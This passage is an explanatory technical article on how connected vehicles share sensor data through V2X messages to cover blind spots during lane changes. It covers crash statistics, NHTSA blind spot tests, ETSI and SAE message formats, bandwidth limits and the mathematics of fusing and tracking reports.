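# Sharing sensor views between connected vehicles to cover blind spots, and whether a car should override a driver's lane change

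## Lane-change collisions and what one car cannot see

A lane-change collision happens when a driver moves sideways into space that another vehicle already occupies or is about to reach. Many new cars have sensors that monitor the lanes beside and behind them. Connected vehicles also exchange data by radio, which could reveal traffic that neither the driver nor the car's own sensors can detect. Engineers and regulators then have to decide what the car should do with this information if the driver starts to change lanes anyway.

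A driver is travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h) behind a truck in the slow lane of a straight road. She signals and begins to move out as a car in the next lane comes up from behind at 50 mph (80 km/h). The speeds in this example come from a track test in the *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. In that test, a robot at the wheel of the slower car switches on the turn signal when the faster car is 4.9 seconds from drawing level with the slower car's rear end. At a closing speed of 5 mph, the faster car is then only about 11 metres back, a little over two car lengths. About a second later the robot steers toward the other lane, and the slower car drifts toward the line at 0.7 metres per second.

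If the faster car is instead travelling at 65 mph, the highest speed NHTSA uses in its blind spot tests, the same 4.9 seconds corresponds to about 44 metres. The driver has as long to notice the car as before, but it is four times as far away. Engineers call the car making the decision, here the one changing lanes, the ego vehicle.

### How common these crashes are

From 2011 to 2015, the US had about 503,070 lane-change and merge crashes a year, or 8.7 percent of all crashes, according to NHTSA. These crashes killed an average of 542 people a year and injured 188,304. Wang (2019) calculated the averages in *Target Crash Population for Crash Avoidance Technologies in Passenger Vehicles*, and the data are now more than ten years old.

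Wang sorted police-reported crashes into 84 non-overlapping scenarios by how the vehicles were moving just before impact, then matched each scenario to the technology meant to prevent it. A crash counts only if a passenger vehicle (a car, SUV, van or light truck of up to 10,000 pounds) made the critical movement. Data on fatal crashes come from a national register, but data on the rest come from a sampling system, so 503,070 is an estimate. Many minor crashes are never reported to the police. "Injury" covers everything from minor to critical injuries.

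Compared with other crash types in Wang, lane-change crashes are frequent and seldom fatal. Dividing deaths by crashes gives the last column below.

| Crash type | Crashes a year | Share of all crashes | Deaths a year | Share of all deaths | Deaths per 1,000 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change or merge | 503,070 | 8.7% | 542 | 1.6% | 1.1 |
| Rear-end | 1,703,541 | 29.4% | 1,275 | 3.8% | 0.7 |
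| Drifting out of the lane | 1,126,397 | 19.4% | 14,844 | 44.3% | 13.2 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist struck | 111,641 | 1.9% | 4,106 | 12.3% | 36.8 |

The death rate is probably low because both vehicles are travelling the same way, often at similar speeds, whereas a car that drifts out of its lane may hit a tree or oncoming traffic. Most of the harm is therefore injury and vehicle damage. Wang estimated that lane-change crashes cost society $31.7 billion a year in 2017 dollars, 4.2 percent of the cost of all crashes, and counted 860,726 vehicles damaged each year in lane-change crashes that hurt nobody.

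The Volpe Center, a research arm of the US Department of Transportation, reached a different count for the same period, with 644,099 lane-change crashes a year, 752 of them fatal. NHTSA also cites these figures. Volpe's count includes vehicles that were turning, parking, changing lanes or drifting alongside traffic going the same way, and such totals depend on which crashes the analyst includes.

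In the same data, the typical lane-change crash happened in ordinary conditions. Of the crashes that injured someone, 93 percent happened on straight roads, 86 percent on level roads and 76 percent in daylight. Where the records include the posted speed limit, roads posted at 45 mph or less accounted for 70 percent of injuries but only 29 percent of deaths. On faster roads, a car approaching from behind can travel a long way during one lane change.

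### Why a driver misses the other vehicle

Some of these drivers did not look, or looked and misjudged the other car's speed. Others looked but could not have seen the other car, and the crash totals do not separate the two groups. A driver who looks may be unable to see the other car for three reasons, each with a different remedy.

The most familiar reason a driver misses another vehicle is that it is in the blind zone, the area beside and behind the car that the mirrors don't show. For its tests, NHTSA defines this zone as two rectangles, one along each side of the car, each 2.5 metres wide and extending backward from the rear edge of the side mirror's housing. Their length varies with the difference in speed between the two vehicles, so the zone covers a little more than the area the mirrors miss and can include a car that is still behind but approaching quickly. A glance over the shoulder,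 or a sensor in the rear corner of the car, can detect a vehicle that is simply alongside.

An approaching car can also be too far back for the sensors to detect, even when nothing blocks the view. By the time it comes within range, the ego vehicle may already be across the line. In the 65 mph case above, a sensor with a range of 20 metres would detect the other car a little over two seconds before it drew level. A longer-range sensor solves this problem, at least on an open road.

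The remaining cause is obstruction, where something solid hides the other vehicle. A van following the ego vehicle closely can hide a motorcycle from both the driver's mirrors and the car's rear sensors until the motorcyclist pulls out to overtake both vehicles. A truck in the next lane can hide a car coming up on its far side, which then cuts in ahead of the truck and into the gap the ego vehicle is about to take. On an entry ramp, a concrete barrier may hide the main road from the merging driver until shortly before the lanes join. Longer sensor range does not help in these cases, because cameras, radar and ultrasound all need a mostly clear path to the object. Detecting the hidden vehicle earlier would require a view from another position.

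### What on-board sensors cover

A blind spot warning system alerts the driver to a vehicle in, or approaching, the blind zone. Current systems use radar, cameras or ultrasonic sensors, alone or in combination, usually mounted on the sides or rear of the car. Ultrasonic sensors, also used in parking aids, time the echo of a sound pulse and reach only a few metres. Radar reaches further, measures closing speed directly and works in the dark. A camera is better at telling a car from a guardrail, but it needs light and a clean lens.

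The alert is most often a small lamp in the mirror glass, on the mirror housing or at the foot of the windscreen pillar. It typically glows steadily while a vehicle is in the zone. If the driver signals toward that vehicle, the lamp may start to flash, and some cars add a beep or a vibration in the seat or steering wheel.

Products sold under similar names differ a good deal in reach. Short-range systems cover roughly the area beside the car and supplement the mirrors. Long-range systems, which General Motors sells as Lane Change Alert, look far enough back to catch a fast car while it is still approaching, and crash records favour this longer-range kind. NHTSA adopted one test suited to each:

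- In the converge-and-diverge test, both cars travel at 45 mph, two lanes apart, with the nose of the other car one metre ahead of the ego vehicle's tail. The other car moves into the adjacent lane, stays there for at least three seconds and moves away again. The warning must appear within 300 milliseconds of any part of that car entering the blind zone.
- In the pass-by test, the ego vehicle holds 45 mph while the other car overtakes it in the adjacent lane at 50, 55, 60 and then 65 mph. The same 300-millisecond limit applies once the front of the other car enters the zone.

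The agency had run both tests on ten cars from model years 2019 and 2020. Only five passed every converge-and-diverge run. In the pass-by test, two cars passed at a 5 mph speed difference and failed at every higher one, as one would expect of short-range equipment. But two others failed at 5 mph and passed at every higher difference. Four of the ten gave a proper warning on one side but not on the other under the same test condition. The cars are now six or seven years old, so the results are a poor guide to the newest systems, but they show that blind-zone detection was inconsistent even in easy conditions.

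The blind spot tests are run in easy conditions, with two vehicles on a straight track in daylight and nothing between them. NHTSA's pedestrian braking tests include one in which a child-sized dummy runs out from behind a parked vehicle. None of the blind spot tests hides the other vehicle in this way, so a car can pass all of them without being able to deal with a hidden vehicle.

Some warning systems also don't work in slow traffic because they switch on only above a minimum speed. In model year 2024, that minimum ranged from zero to 32 km/h and averaged 10 km/h, and about 12 percent of equipped vehicles had a threshold above 20 km/h. A driver crawling in a blocked lane may therefore get no warning when pulling out into fast-moving traffic. Several companies and industry groups asked NHTSA to test for this situation. It declined for now, partly because of these thresholds and partly because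 the crash data are limited. Travel speed was unknown or unrecorded in 60 percent of fatal lane-change crashes and 68 percent of those with injuries.

Even so, blind spot warning has spread quickly. It was standard on 5.8 percent of the US fleet in model year 2018 and on 57 percent in model year 2024. Wang's crash figures for 2011 to 2015 therefore describe traffic in which few cars had it. Carmakers do not have to pass the new tests, which are part of a consumer information programme that gives passing cars a checkmark on a government website. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) delayed the tests' start from model year 2026 to 2027, with early credit for 2026 cars whose makers attest that they pass.

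### What radio contact adds

Vehicle-to-vehicle communication (V2V) is direct radio exchange between vehicles. The broader term V2X also covers exchange with other equipment, such as roadside units. Radio is well suited to detecting hidden vehicles because a signal can often get past a van that completely blocks a camera's view, although large vehicles and buildings weaken the signal.

If the motorcycle behind the van has a transmitter, it can broadcast its position, speed and heading, and the ego vehicle can calculate that something is about to overtake, even though its own sensors have detected nothing. If only the van has a transmitter, its rear sensors may detect the motorcycle, and the van can pass that detection on to the ego vehicle, which cannot detect the motorcycle itself. Combining several vehicles' sensor information into one picture of the surroundings is called cooperative perception.

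Range grows for the same reason. A car 100 metres back can report its presence long before a short-range sensor would detect it. But in every case, someone in the right place has to be transmitting. The fraction of vehicles that can send and receive the messages is called the equipped share, and a car surrounded by vehicles without radios can rely only on its mirrors and its own sensors.

Some production cars already use V2V for simpler purposes. Jervis (2026), in *Now your Volvo can talk to other cars, warning of pedestrians, roadworks*, reported that electric Volvo models can warn other drivers of hazards. A roadworks alert can be useful even if the location it gives is imprecise. But to judge whether a gap in the next lane is free, the ego vehicle needs to know another car's position to within a lane's width, and how that position is changing from moment to moment. In 2024 NHTSA rejected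 a suggestion to include V2X in its pedestrian tests, noting that US government research had not yet determined whether cellular V2X could support safety-critical crash avoidance.

### Warning, intervention and help from the other car

If the ego vehicle's own sensors or a radio message indicate that the lane is not free, the vehicle can warn the driver by flashing a lamp or vibrating the seat. The driver still decides what to do. She may cancel the manoeuvre, carry on because she has seen the other car and judges the gap large enough, or fail to notice the warning.

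Blind spot intervention steers or brakes the car to stop it from moving into an occupied lane, typically after the driver has ignored a warning. Some systems work only when the turn signal is on, and some only when the warning function is turned on. Intervention is less common than warning, and was standard on 29 percent of model year 2024 vehicles. To pass NHTSA's tests, the system must prevent any contact with the other car without pushing its own car over the far side of its lane.

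An automatic system may steer or brake when no collision is coming, which is called a false intervention. NHTSA tests for one version of this by placing the other car two lanes away. The ego vehicle then moves safely into the empty lane between them, and the system must not intervene.

Alternatively, the approaching car can slow down to open a gap, or move one lane further over if that lane is clear. Human drivers do this when they see a turn signal ahead and lift off the accelerator. If both vehicles are connected, the ego vehicle could radio its intention before it starts to change lanes, and the other car or its driver could agree to make room or refuse.

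## What connected vehicles tell each other

Connected vehicles broadcast two main kinds of safety message. In a status message, a vehicle reports its own position, speed and heading. In a collective perception message, it also lists the objects its sensors have detected, including vehicles with no radio, such as the motorcycle behind the van in the earlier example.

Europe and the US have separate standards for these messages. ETSI's *Cooperative Awareness Service* (2025) and ETSI's *Collective Perception Service* (2023) define the European versions. ETSI is a telecommunications standards body. In the US, the engineering association SAE International sets the standards. SAE International's *V2X Communications Message Set Dictionary* (2024) contains the message formats, and SAE International's *V2X Sensor-Sharing for Cooperative and Automated Driving* (2022) describes how vehicles and roadside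 units should share detections. The current editions are:

| Message | Europe | US |
|---|---|---|
| Status message | Cooperative Awareness Message, ETSI TS 103 900, version 2.2.1 (February 2025) | Basic Safety Message, SAE J2735 (September 2024) |
| Collective perception message | Collective Perception Message, ETSI TS 103 324, version 2.1.1 (June 2023) | Sensor Data Sharing Message, SAE J3224 (August 2022) |

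The 2024 edition of J2735 restored compatibility with the 2020 edition, which the 2023 edition had broken.

### The status message

A European status message always contains the sender's position and its fast-changing data. To save radio capacity, the sender adds slower-changing data only to some messages.

| Field | Content | How often the sender includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Latitude and longitude, with the time of the measurement | Every message |
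| Speed and heading | How fast the vehicle is moving, and in which direction | Every message |
| Size | Length and width | Every message |
| Exterior lights | Includes the turn signals | At most every half second |
| Path history | A trail of recent positions | At most every half second |
| Lane position | The lane the sender is in | Optional, about once a second |
| Path prediction | The sender's likely path ahead | Optional, about once a second |

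US vehicles transmit much the same core data. A receiver needs a long truck's length to calculate where its back is, because ETSI measures a vehicle's position at the centre of its front edge. Vehicles send their turn signal status with the less frequent data, so another car may receive it half a second after the driver switches the signal on. Motorcycles and bicycles add detailed data about their motion to every message.

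Under ETSI's rules, the sending rate depends on how the vehicle is moving. A vehicle sends a new message once it has travelled more than 4 metres, changed speed by more than 0.5 metres per second or turned by more than 4 degrees since the last one. The interval is never shorter than 100 milliseconds or longer than one second. A car at 65 mph covers 4 metres in about 0.14 seconds, so it sends five to seven messages a second, depending on how often its equipment checks the rule. A stationary car sends one a second. US vehicles normally send ten a second.

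When the radio channel is busy, European vehicles leave longer gaps between messages, up to one second. A receiver can easily extrapolate the position of a car moving at a steady speed across that gap. But if the car brakes at 3 metres per second squared for the full second, the extrapolated position will be 1.5 metres too far forward. Receivers do not forward status messages, so the ego vehicle has to be within direct radio range of the sender.

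### Placing the sender in a lane

To judge a lane change, the ego vehicle has to convert the sender's latitude and longitude into a distance ahead or behind and a distance to one side. It first moves the reported position forward by the sender's speed multiplied by the age of the measurement. At 65 mph, a car travels 2.9 metres in 100 milliseconds. The ego vehicle then calculates how far the sender is to the east (E) and north (N) of itself, and rotates those distances by its own heading ψ, measured clockwise from north:

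- distance ahead = E sin ψ + N cos ψ
- distance to the right = E cos ψ − N sin ψ

A negative result means the other car is behind or to the left. For the car approaching at 65 mph in the next lane to the left, the calculation should give about −44 metres lengthwise and −3.6 metres sideways, if the lanes are 3.6 metres wide and both cars are centred in them. The receiver can treat any sideways distance under 1.8 metres as its own lane, and 1.8 to 5.4 metres as the next lane. A sideways error of more than 1.8 metres therefore puts the other car in the wrong lane, and ordinary satellite positioning can be off by that much.

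Curves cause a similar error even when both positions are exact. On a bend of radius R, a vehicle following in the same lane at distance d appears to be about d²/2R to one side. At 44 metres on a bend with a 500-metre radius, the offset is 1.9 metres, enough to make the following vehicle appear to be in the next lane.

Path history corrects for this. The ego vehicle recently drove the stretch of road where the approaching car is now, so it can measure that car's sideways distance from its own stored trail instead of from a straight line. For a vehicle ahead, it can use the trail in that vehicle's messages. The method needs an adjustment if either vehicle changed lanes along the way. A vehicle that has identified its own lane can also transmit it, but this field is optional and depends on whether conditions allow lane detection.

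### The collective perception message

A collective perception message begins with the sender's own position and a reference time. For each object, the sender must give an identification number, a position and the time of measurement, expressed as an offset from the reference time. It can add the object's speed, acceleration, orientation, size and type. For example, a van might report a motorcycle 12 metres behind it, measured 80 milliseconds before the reference time. Because the van gives the motorcycle's position relative to its own, any error in the van's position shifts the motorcycle's calculated position by the same amount.

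The sender has to attach an uncertainty, at 95 percent confidence, to each value describing position or motion. If the van reports a distance of 12 metres with an uncertainty of 1 metre, the true distance should be between 11 and 13 metres about 19 times out of 20.

A separate score from 0 to 15 rates the detection's overall quality. It averages ratings of the detector's confidence, its recent success in finding the object, and how long it has tracked the object. Under ETSI's default settings, an object needs a score above 3 to qualify for the message. This threshold is lenient, since one successful detection gives a score of at least 5 even if the detector's confidence is close to zero.

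For vehicles, including motorcycles, the sender includes a qualifying object if any of these is true:

- its sensors detected the object for the first time after the last round of messages;
- the object has moved more than 4 metres since the sender last reported it;
- its speed has changed by more than 0.5 metres per second;
- its direction of travel has changed by at least 4 degrees;
- the sender has not reported it for a second.

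Pedestrians, cyclists and animals can change direction suddenly, so a simpler rule applies to them. The sender reports each new one, and reports all of them again if any has gone unreported for half a second. Vehicles run these checks every 0.1 to 1 second.

A spot on the road may be occupied even if the message lists no object there. The sender may have reported the object in an earlier message, or its sensors may have had no view of that spot. The message therefore gives the total number of objects the sender is tracking and, about once a second, also describes the area each sensor covers. A receiver can draw lines from the sensor past the edges of each reported object and mark the area behind it as hidden rather than empty, a distinction that is important for lane changes.

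Object identification numbers help the receiver follow an object from one message to the next. Vehicles change their own identifiers from time to time to protect privacy. When that happens, the sender also gives every object a new number and reports it as newly detected, so the receiver has to match the objects again.

### How much data the channel can carry

An object list contains only finished detections, so if the van's software fails to recognise a motorcycle, the motorcycle never reaches the list. Sharing data from an earlier stage of processing gives the receiving vehicle a chance to find it, but takes far more bandwidth. The van could send raw camera images or lidar scans (lidar measures distances with laser pulses), or features, which are numerical summaries that a neural network computes partway between the raw data and the final detections.

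*Selective Cooperative Perception via Blind Spot Reasoning and Agentic Dialogue* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives typical rates for object lists and raw data. *SRA-CP* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper figure of 2 megabytes per frame (one complete sensor snapshot) for features.

| What the vehicle sends | Typical data rate per vehicle |
|---|---|
| List of 10 to 20 objects, ten times a second | Under 100 kilobits per second |
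| Neural-network features | Up to about 300 megabits per second |
| Raw sensor data | Gigabits per second |

All vehicles within range share one radio channel. A standard 10 MHz channel of the Wi-Fi-based vehicle radio typically carries about 6 megabits per second. Sixty vehicles each sending object lists at 100 kilobits per second would fill it, even with no gaps or collisions between transmissions. One vehicle sending features at the upper rate would need 50 channels. Separate links between pairs of vehicles would make the problem worse, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of vehicles.

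Even object lists are sometimes too long for one message, so the sender splits the list and puts the highest-priority objects first. An object's priority rises with its quality score, with any change in its position, speed or direction, and with the time since the sender last reported it.

### Two incompatible kinds of radio

Vehicles can exchange these messages directly over two families of radio technology. One is based on Wi-Fi and is called DSRC in the US and ITS-G5 in Europe. The other, which includes LTE-V2X, is based on mobile phone technology but can connect vehicles without a base station. Both can reach several hundred metres on an open road, far more than the 44 metres in the example.

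The two types of radio differ in how vehicles share the channel. A Wi-Fi-based radio waits until the channel is clear and can transmit within milliseconds, although transmissions may overlap in heavy traffic. A cellular-based radio reserves time slots in advance, which can add a delay of up to about 100 milliseconds. Two cars closing at 20 mph get 0.9 metres nearer in that time, and the receiver can use the message's time stamp to correct for most of this change.

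Incompatibility is the bigger obstacle, because neither kind of radio can decode the other's signals. SAE International originally designed its message dictionary for DSRC, but the 2020 edition made it independent of the radio. Both kinds of radio can now carry the same message, but cars with different kinds still cannot exchange it. Industry groups have backed different kinds. In the European CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *White Paper Connected and Cooperative Automated Driving (CCAD)* (2023), the consortium's members concentrate on ITS-G5, while SAE International's *Vehicle-Level Validation Test Procedures for V2V Safety Communications* (2026) apply to LTE-V2X.

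### Sending only what another vehicle needs

Vehicles can save capacity by leaving out information that nobody nearby needs. Under ETSI's rules, a sender that can use several channels should drop the objects with the lowest "value of information" when it nears its limit. The standard suggests several ways to calculate this value. For example, an object can score low because other vehicles have just reported it or because it broadcasts its own status messages. *Accuracy and relevance* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) evaluated two scoring formulas and found that both ranked objects more accurately than the current rules.

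These scores estimate how useful an object is to the surrounding vehicles in general. SRA-CP, the system that Liu and colleagues designed, starts from the needs of one particular receiver:

1. Each vehicle regularly broadcasts a small map of the areas its sensors can and cannot cover.
2. The ego vehicle estimates which of its own hidden areas could contain a danger.
3. If the risk is high enough, it finds a vehicle whose map covers the hidden area and sends a request.
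4. That vehicle returns features from the most useful parts of its view, within a fixed data limit.

If no vehicle can help, the ego vehicle relies on its own sensors.

Liu and colleagues tested SRA-CP on OPV2V, a set of 73 simulated traffic scenes with two to seven connected vehicles in each. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports ones that do not exist. With 20 percent of the data used in a full exchange, SRA-CP scored less than one point lower on safety-critical objects and about two points lower on all objects. For the riskiest group, it scored 49.6, compared with 49.9 for a full exchange and 35.8 for no sharing, counting a detection as correct if it overlapped the true object by at least half.

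The paper also reports a 15 percent improvement on critical objects over Where2comm, an earlier method that selects data without considering risk, but the largest gain in its results tables is about 13 percent. Across all objects, Where2comm did slightly better by the same measure.

The risk score is poorly suited to lane changes. Half of it depends on distance, 30 percent on the difference in speed and 20 percent on how close the object is to an intersection. It does not account for the object's lane or whether the object is approaching. A faster car ahead that is pulling away gets the same score as an equally fast car the same distance behind that is catching up, provided both are equally close to an intersection.

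Even a fifth of the data in a full exchange can be too much for the channel described above. If the full exchange takes 300 megabits per second, SRA-CP would need 60, ten times the channel's capacity. Liu and colleagues also tried limiting each link to 5 kilobytes per frame, or 400 kilobits per second at ten frames a second. Under that limit, the system kept about half of the benefit of full sharing for objects above the lowest risk threshold, and about a third for the riskiest group.

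Wang, Karlsson and colleagues (2026), in *ITS Fairy*, built a roadside server that collects status and collective perception messages from all connected vehicles nearby and finds the objects missing from each vehicle's own reports. It assumes that the vehicle and the missing object will both continue at constant velocity for 10 seconds, and sends the object's details if the two would come within 5 metres of each other. It would send the details of a hidden car overtaking in the next lane before the ego vehicle began to move over, since the two would pass about 3.6 metres apart, centre to centre.

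Wang and colleagues simulated merges with a building between the two lanes. For each encounter, they recorded the shortest time to closest approach that a vehicle's own software calculated. At 120 km/h, the median was at most 0.08 seconds without the server and 3.83 seconds with it. When the server updated its analysis five or ten times a second, the benefit remained even with 80 percent of its messages randomly lost. With one update a second and the same losses, the benefit largely disappeared at 100 km/h and above. The simulation did not model a radio channel, and the experiments did not compare the system with one that sends data about every nearby object, so the bandwidth saving is unknown.

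Ma and colleagues replaced the exchange of sensor data with short written questions and answers. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, checks the ego vehicle's front-camera images for anything blocking a view that matters for the planned manoeuvre. A geometric calculation then selects a connected vehicle to query. The reply gives the type of object, its rough distance and how it is moving. Each message is under 500 bytes, and in typical city driving fewer than one frame in a thousand requires a message.

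On recordings from two real cars, the best two of the four models identified 80 and 83 percent of the blind spots that experienced drivers had marked as critical. But they took 12 to 15 seconds to analyse each frame, and in the track test described earlier, the approaching car draws level only 4.9 seconds after the driver signals. The two models, GPT-4o and Claude 3, date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. However, the system used only a forward-facing camera, and it described distances as "close" or "medium", which is too vague to show whether a car will fit into a gap.

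## How a car combines other cars' views with its own

A van's message may place a motorcycle 12 metres behind the van. The receiving car has to convert this into the motorcycle's current position relative to itself, allowing for the time since the van's sensors detected it. If the car's own radar has also detected the motorcycle, the software has to match the two reports and produce a single position from them. Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues (2026), in *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data Can Improve*, divide this work into alignment in time and space, association, and fusion. A tracker then follows the merged object over time.

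### Converting positions and times

Each vehicle measures positions on axes fixed to its own body. Shan, Narula and colleagues (2020), in *Demonstrations of Cooperative Perception*, convert a detection in two steps, from the sender's axes to a map of the ground and from the map to the receiver's axes. Let x be the distance ahead of the sender and y the distance to its right. If the sender is at map position (Eₛ, Nₛ), measured east and north, and its heading is ψₛ, the object's map position is:

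- E = Eₛ + x sin ψₛ + y cos ψₛ
- N = Nₛ + x cos ψₛ − y sin ψₛ

The receiver then subtracts its own position and rotates the result by its own heading, using the same formulas as for a status message.

Suppose the van is 15 metres directly behind the ego vehicle on a bend, and their headings differ by 5 degrees. A motorcycle 12 metres directly behind the van is then 27 metres behind the ego vehicle and about 1 metre to one side.

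Each conversion adds uncertainty, because both vehicles' estimates of their own positions contain errors. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. In one setting that Shan and colleagues simulated, the typical error (standard deviation) was 0.5 metres for the sensor and 0.25 metres for each vehicle's position. The three errors combine to 0.61 metres, not counting any error in heading.

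Two vehicles can also work out their relative position from objects that both have detected. The method in *Robust Collaborative Perception without External Localization and Clock Devices* (2024) matches the pattern of objects in one vehicle's view to the pattern in the other's. It uses the match to estimate the offset in position, heading and clock time, and discards the message if too few objects match.

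To correct for time, the receiver combines the sender's position and heading at the moment of measurement with its own current position and heading. That is enough to place a parked car. If the object is moving, the receiver must also estimate how far it has moved since the measurement, as it does with a status message. This is easiest on the map, between the two conversions. If the reported speed is wrong by 1 metre per second and the measurement is 150 milliseconds old, the corrected position is off by another 0.15 metres.

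### Deciding which reports describe the same vehicle

A simple way to match reports is to calculate the distance between every pair, join the closest pair, and repeat until no close pairs remain. Mohammadisarab and colleagues use a version of this "greedy" method that always treats two objects from the same sensor as different vehicles. Other algorithms look for the set of matches with the smallest total distance, which avoids some early mistakes but takes more computation.

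Whether a distance is large depends on how accurate the reports are. A common test divides the gap between two positions by their combined uncertainty:

- separation = |x₁ − x₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two reports. If the reports are 3 metres apart and their standard deviations are 2 metres and 1 metre, the separation is 1.3, and they could easily describe one vehicle. If the reports are the same distance apart but both standard deviations are 0.3 metres, the separation is 7, and there are almost certainly two vehicles. Differences in speed, heading and size can help settle doubtful cases.

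Once the receiver has matched an object, it doesn't have to start again with every message. *A Novel Probabilistic V2X Data Fusion Framework for Cooperative Perception* (Shan, Narula and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which the receiver stores the identification number that each sender uses for an object. It looks for a stored number first and calculates match probabilities only for objects it can't find that way. When a sender changes its identifiers for privacy, the receiver has to go back to calculating probabilities.

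When matching reports to vehicles, the receiving car can mistake two reports of one car for two cars. This creates a ghost vehicle, which could block a safe lane change or cause a false intervention. The receiving car can also mistake a motorcycle and the car beside it for a single vehicle, and so lose track of a real one. In a highway simulation with half the vehicles connected, Mohammadisarab and colleagues found that satellite positioning errors alone added about one ghost vehicle to every 50-metre band of distance from the receiving car.

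### Merging two estimates

When two independent reports describe the same vehicle, the receiver should average them and give more weight to the more accurate one. The standard rule weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation:

- x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)
- 1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

Suppose the ego vehicle's radar places an approaching car 44 metres back, with a standard deviation of 2 metres. A connected car places it 41 metres back, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The weights are 1/4 and 1, or 20 and 80 percent, so the merged distance is 41.6 metres. Its variance is 1/(0.25 + 1) = 0.8, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.9 metres. The merged estimate is more accurate than either report, and even the poorer report has helped a little. (ETSI's messages state uncertainty at 95 percent confidence, which is about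 twice the standard deviation, so the receiver has to halve those values first.)

The rule fails if the reports are not independent. Suppose the van detects a car with a standard deviation of 1 metre and broadcasts its position. A truck receives the message, adds the car to its own object list and broadcasts it again. The ego vehicle now has two reports of the same measurement, but the rule lowers the standard deviation to 0.71 metres. If two vehicles pass the same estimate back and forth a hundred times, which takes ten seconds at ten messages a second, the calculated figure falls to 0.1 metres. A new, independent report with a standard deviation of 1 metre would then get a weight of only 1 percent, so the receiver's estimate would stay close to the old position after the car had moved.

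Receivers could avoid this if every message listed the sources behind each estimate. Shan and colleagues rejected that approach in 2022 because it needed fields that ETSI's message format did not have. They used covariance intersection instead, a method that is safe even when the receiver cannot tell how far two estimates share the same information. It replaces the sum in the second formula with a weighted average:

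- 1/σ² = ω/σ₁² + (1 − ω)/σ₂²
- x = σ² [ω x₁/σ₁² + (1 − ω) x₂/σ₂²]

The receiver chooses the weight ω, between 0 and 1, that gives the smallest uncertainty. If the same 1-metre estimate arrives twice, the first formula gives 1 metre for any value of ω, so repeating it has no effect. Shan and colleagues confirmed this with three estimates in two dimensions, where merging the third one ten more times did not change the result.

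The method gives up some accuracy when the reports really are independent. For the 2-metre and 1-metre estimates above, the best ω ignores the poorer report, and the uncertainty stays at 1 metre instead of falling to 0.9. Covariance intersection is more useful in two dimensions, where one report may be better lengthwise and the other better sideways. The standard deviations then become covariance matrices, A and B, which describe the errors in each direction and how they are related. For position estimates a and b, the merged position c and its covariance C are:

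- C⁻¹ = ωA⁻¹ + (1 − ω)B⁻¹
- c = C[ωA⁻¹a + (1 − ω)B⁻¹b]

If one report has errors of 2 metres lengthwise and 0.5 metres sideways, and the other has the reverse, covariance intersection gives a combined error of 0.69 metres in both directions. The inverse-variance rule would give 0.49 metres, which is correct only if the reports are independent.

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends covariance intersection when the estimates may not be independent, and *Fusion or Confusion?* (2026) uses it to combine on-board and V2X data. Both formulas still depend on realistic uncertainty values. If the van reports an uncertainty of 0.5 metres but its position is off by 3 metres, neither formula will correct the error.

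### Tracking the result

A tracker links the merged positions over time. Many systems use a Kalman filter, which predicts each object's current position from its last position and speed, and increases the uncertainty to allow for braking or turning. When a new report arrives, the filter merges it with the prediction, giving more weight to the less uncertain of the two. This also smooths the speed estimate, which the ego vehicle needs to judge how fast a gap is closing.

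Trackers need rules for starting and ending a track. In the simulations by Mohammadisarab and colleagues, an object's first detection only starts the filter, and the object appears in the output after the second detection, 100 milliseconds later. The 2022 system from Shan and colleagues reduces its confidence in an object when another vehicle's sensors should have detected it but did not. A missing report should count for little if that vehicle's view of the object was blocked.

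### Sharing raw data, features or object lists

The steps above combine finished object lists, an approach called late fusion. Vehicles can also combine data at an earlier stage of processing.

| Type | What vehicles send | Main gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | Raw data, such as lidar points | Weak evidence from several vehicles can add up to a detection | Very high data rates and precise alignment |
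| Intermediate fusion | Features from a neural network | Keeps some of that evidence in less data | Vehicles need compatible networks |
| Late fusion | Object lists | Small messages that work with any sensor or software | Objects the sender failed to recognise are lost |

Suppose the van's lidar detects only the front wheel of a motorcycle, and a truck's lidar detects only the rider's shoulder. Each set of points alone may not be enough to identify a motorcycle, but the two together might be.

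*SimBEV2X* (2026) describes intermediate fusion as the most accurate of the three, but the ranking depends on the test. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on simulated lidar data in which early fusion, late fusion and the best of four intermediate models all had an average precision of 96 out of 100. The other three intermediate models scored between 87 and 93.

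Compatibility is a bigger problem for intermediate fusion. *SimBEV2X* points out that accuracy drops sharply when vehicles use different feature networks, because the same numbers mean different things in each network. Carmakers would have to agree on one network or a way to translate between networks, and maintain it through years of software updates.

Old features are also harder to correct than old object lists. A listed object has a velocity, so the receiver can estimate where it is now. A feature map covers a whole scene. The receiver can shift the map to allow for the two vehicles' own movements, but not for the separate movement of every car in it. *CoAnchor* (2026) explains that old features can therefore produce shifted, duplicated or ghost objects.

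Data rate has become less of an obstacle. Yazgan, Mueller and Zoellner (2026), in *Dense Coverage, Sparse Refinement*, reduced a 6.3-megabyte feature map to 1.9 kilobytes. Their system sends a coarse version of the whole map, plus full detail for a few patches where that detail should help detection most. It also replaces the features with short codes from a shared list of 64. On real data from a car and a roadside unit, average precision was 60, compared with 58 for an uncompressed map in a separate test. Sending 1.9 kilobytes ten times a second takes about 150 kilobits per second, not much more than an object list needs.

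For now, the European and US message standards use late fusion. In *CooperDrive*, Qu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a late-fusion system on real cars at Toyota InfoTech Labs. It needed 90 kilobits per second and had an average end-to-end delay of 89 milliseconds. Each car kept its existing detection and planning software. When an object was in the ego vehicle's field of view, the system gave more weight to that vehicle's detections. It gave a remote detection less weight the longer its delay, the lower its confidence score and the less trusted its source.

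### From lidar points to detected boxes

*RSSA* (2026) presents an add-on for intermediate-fusion models, and shows how such a model gets from sensor data to a list of vehicles:

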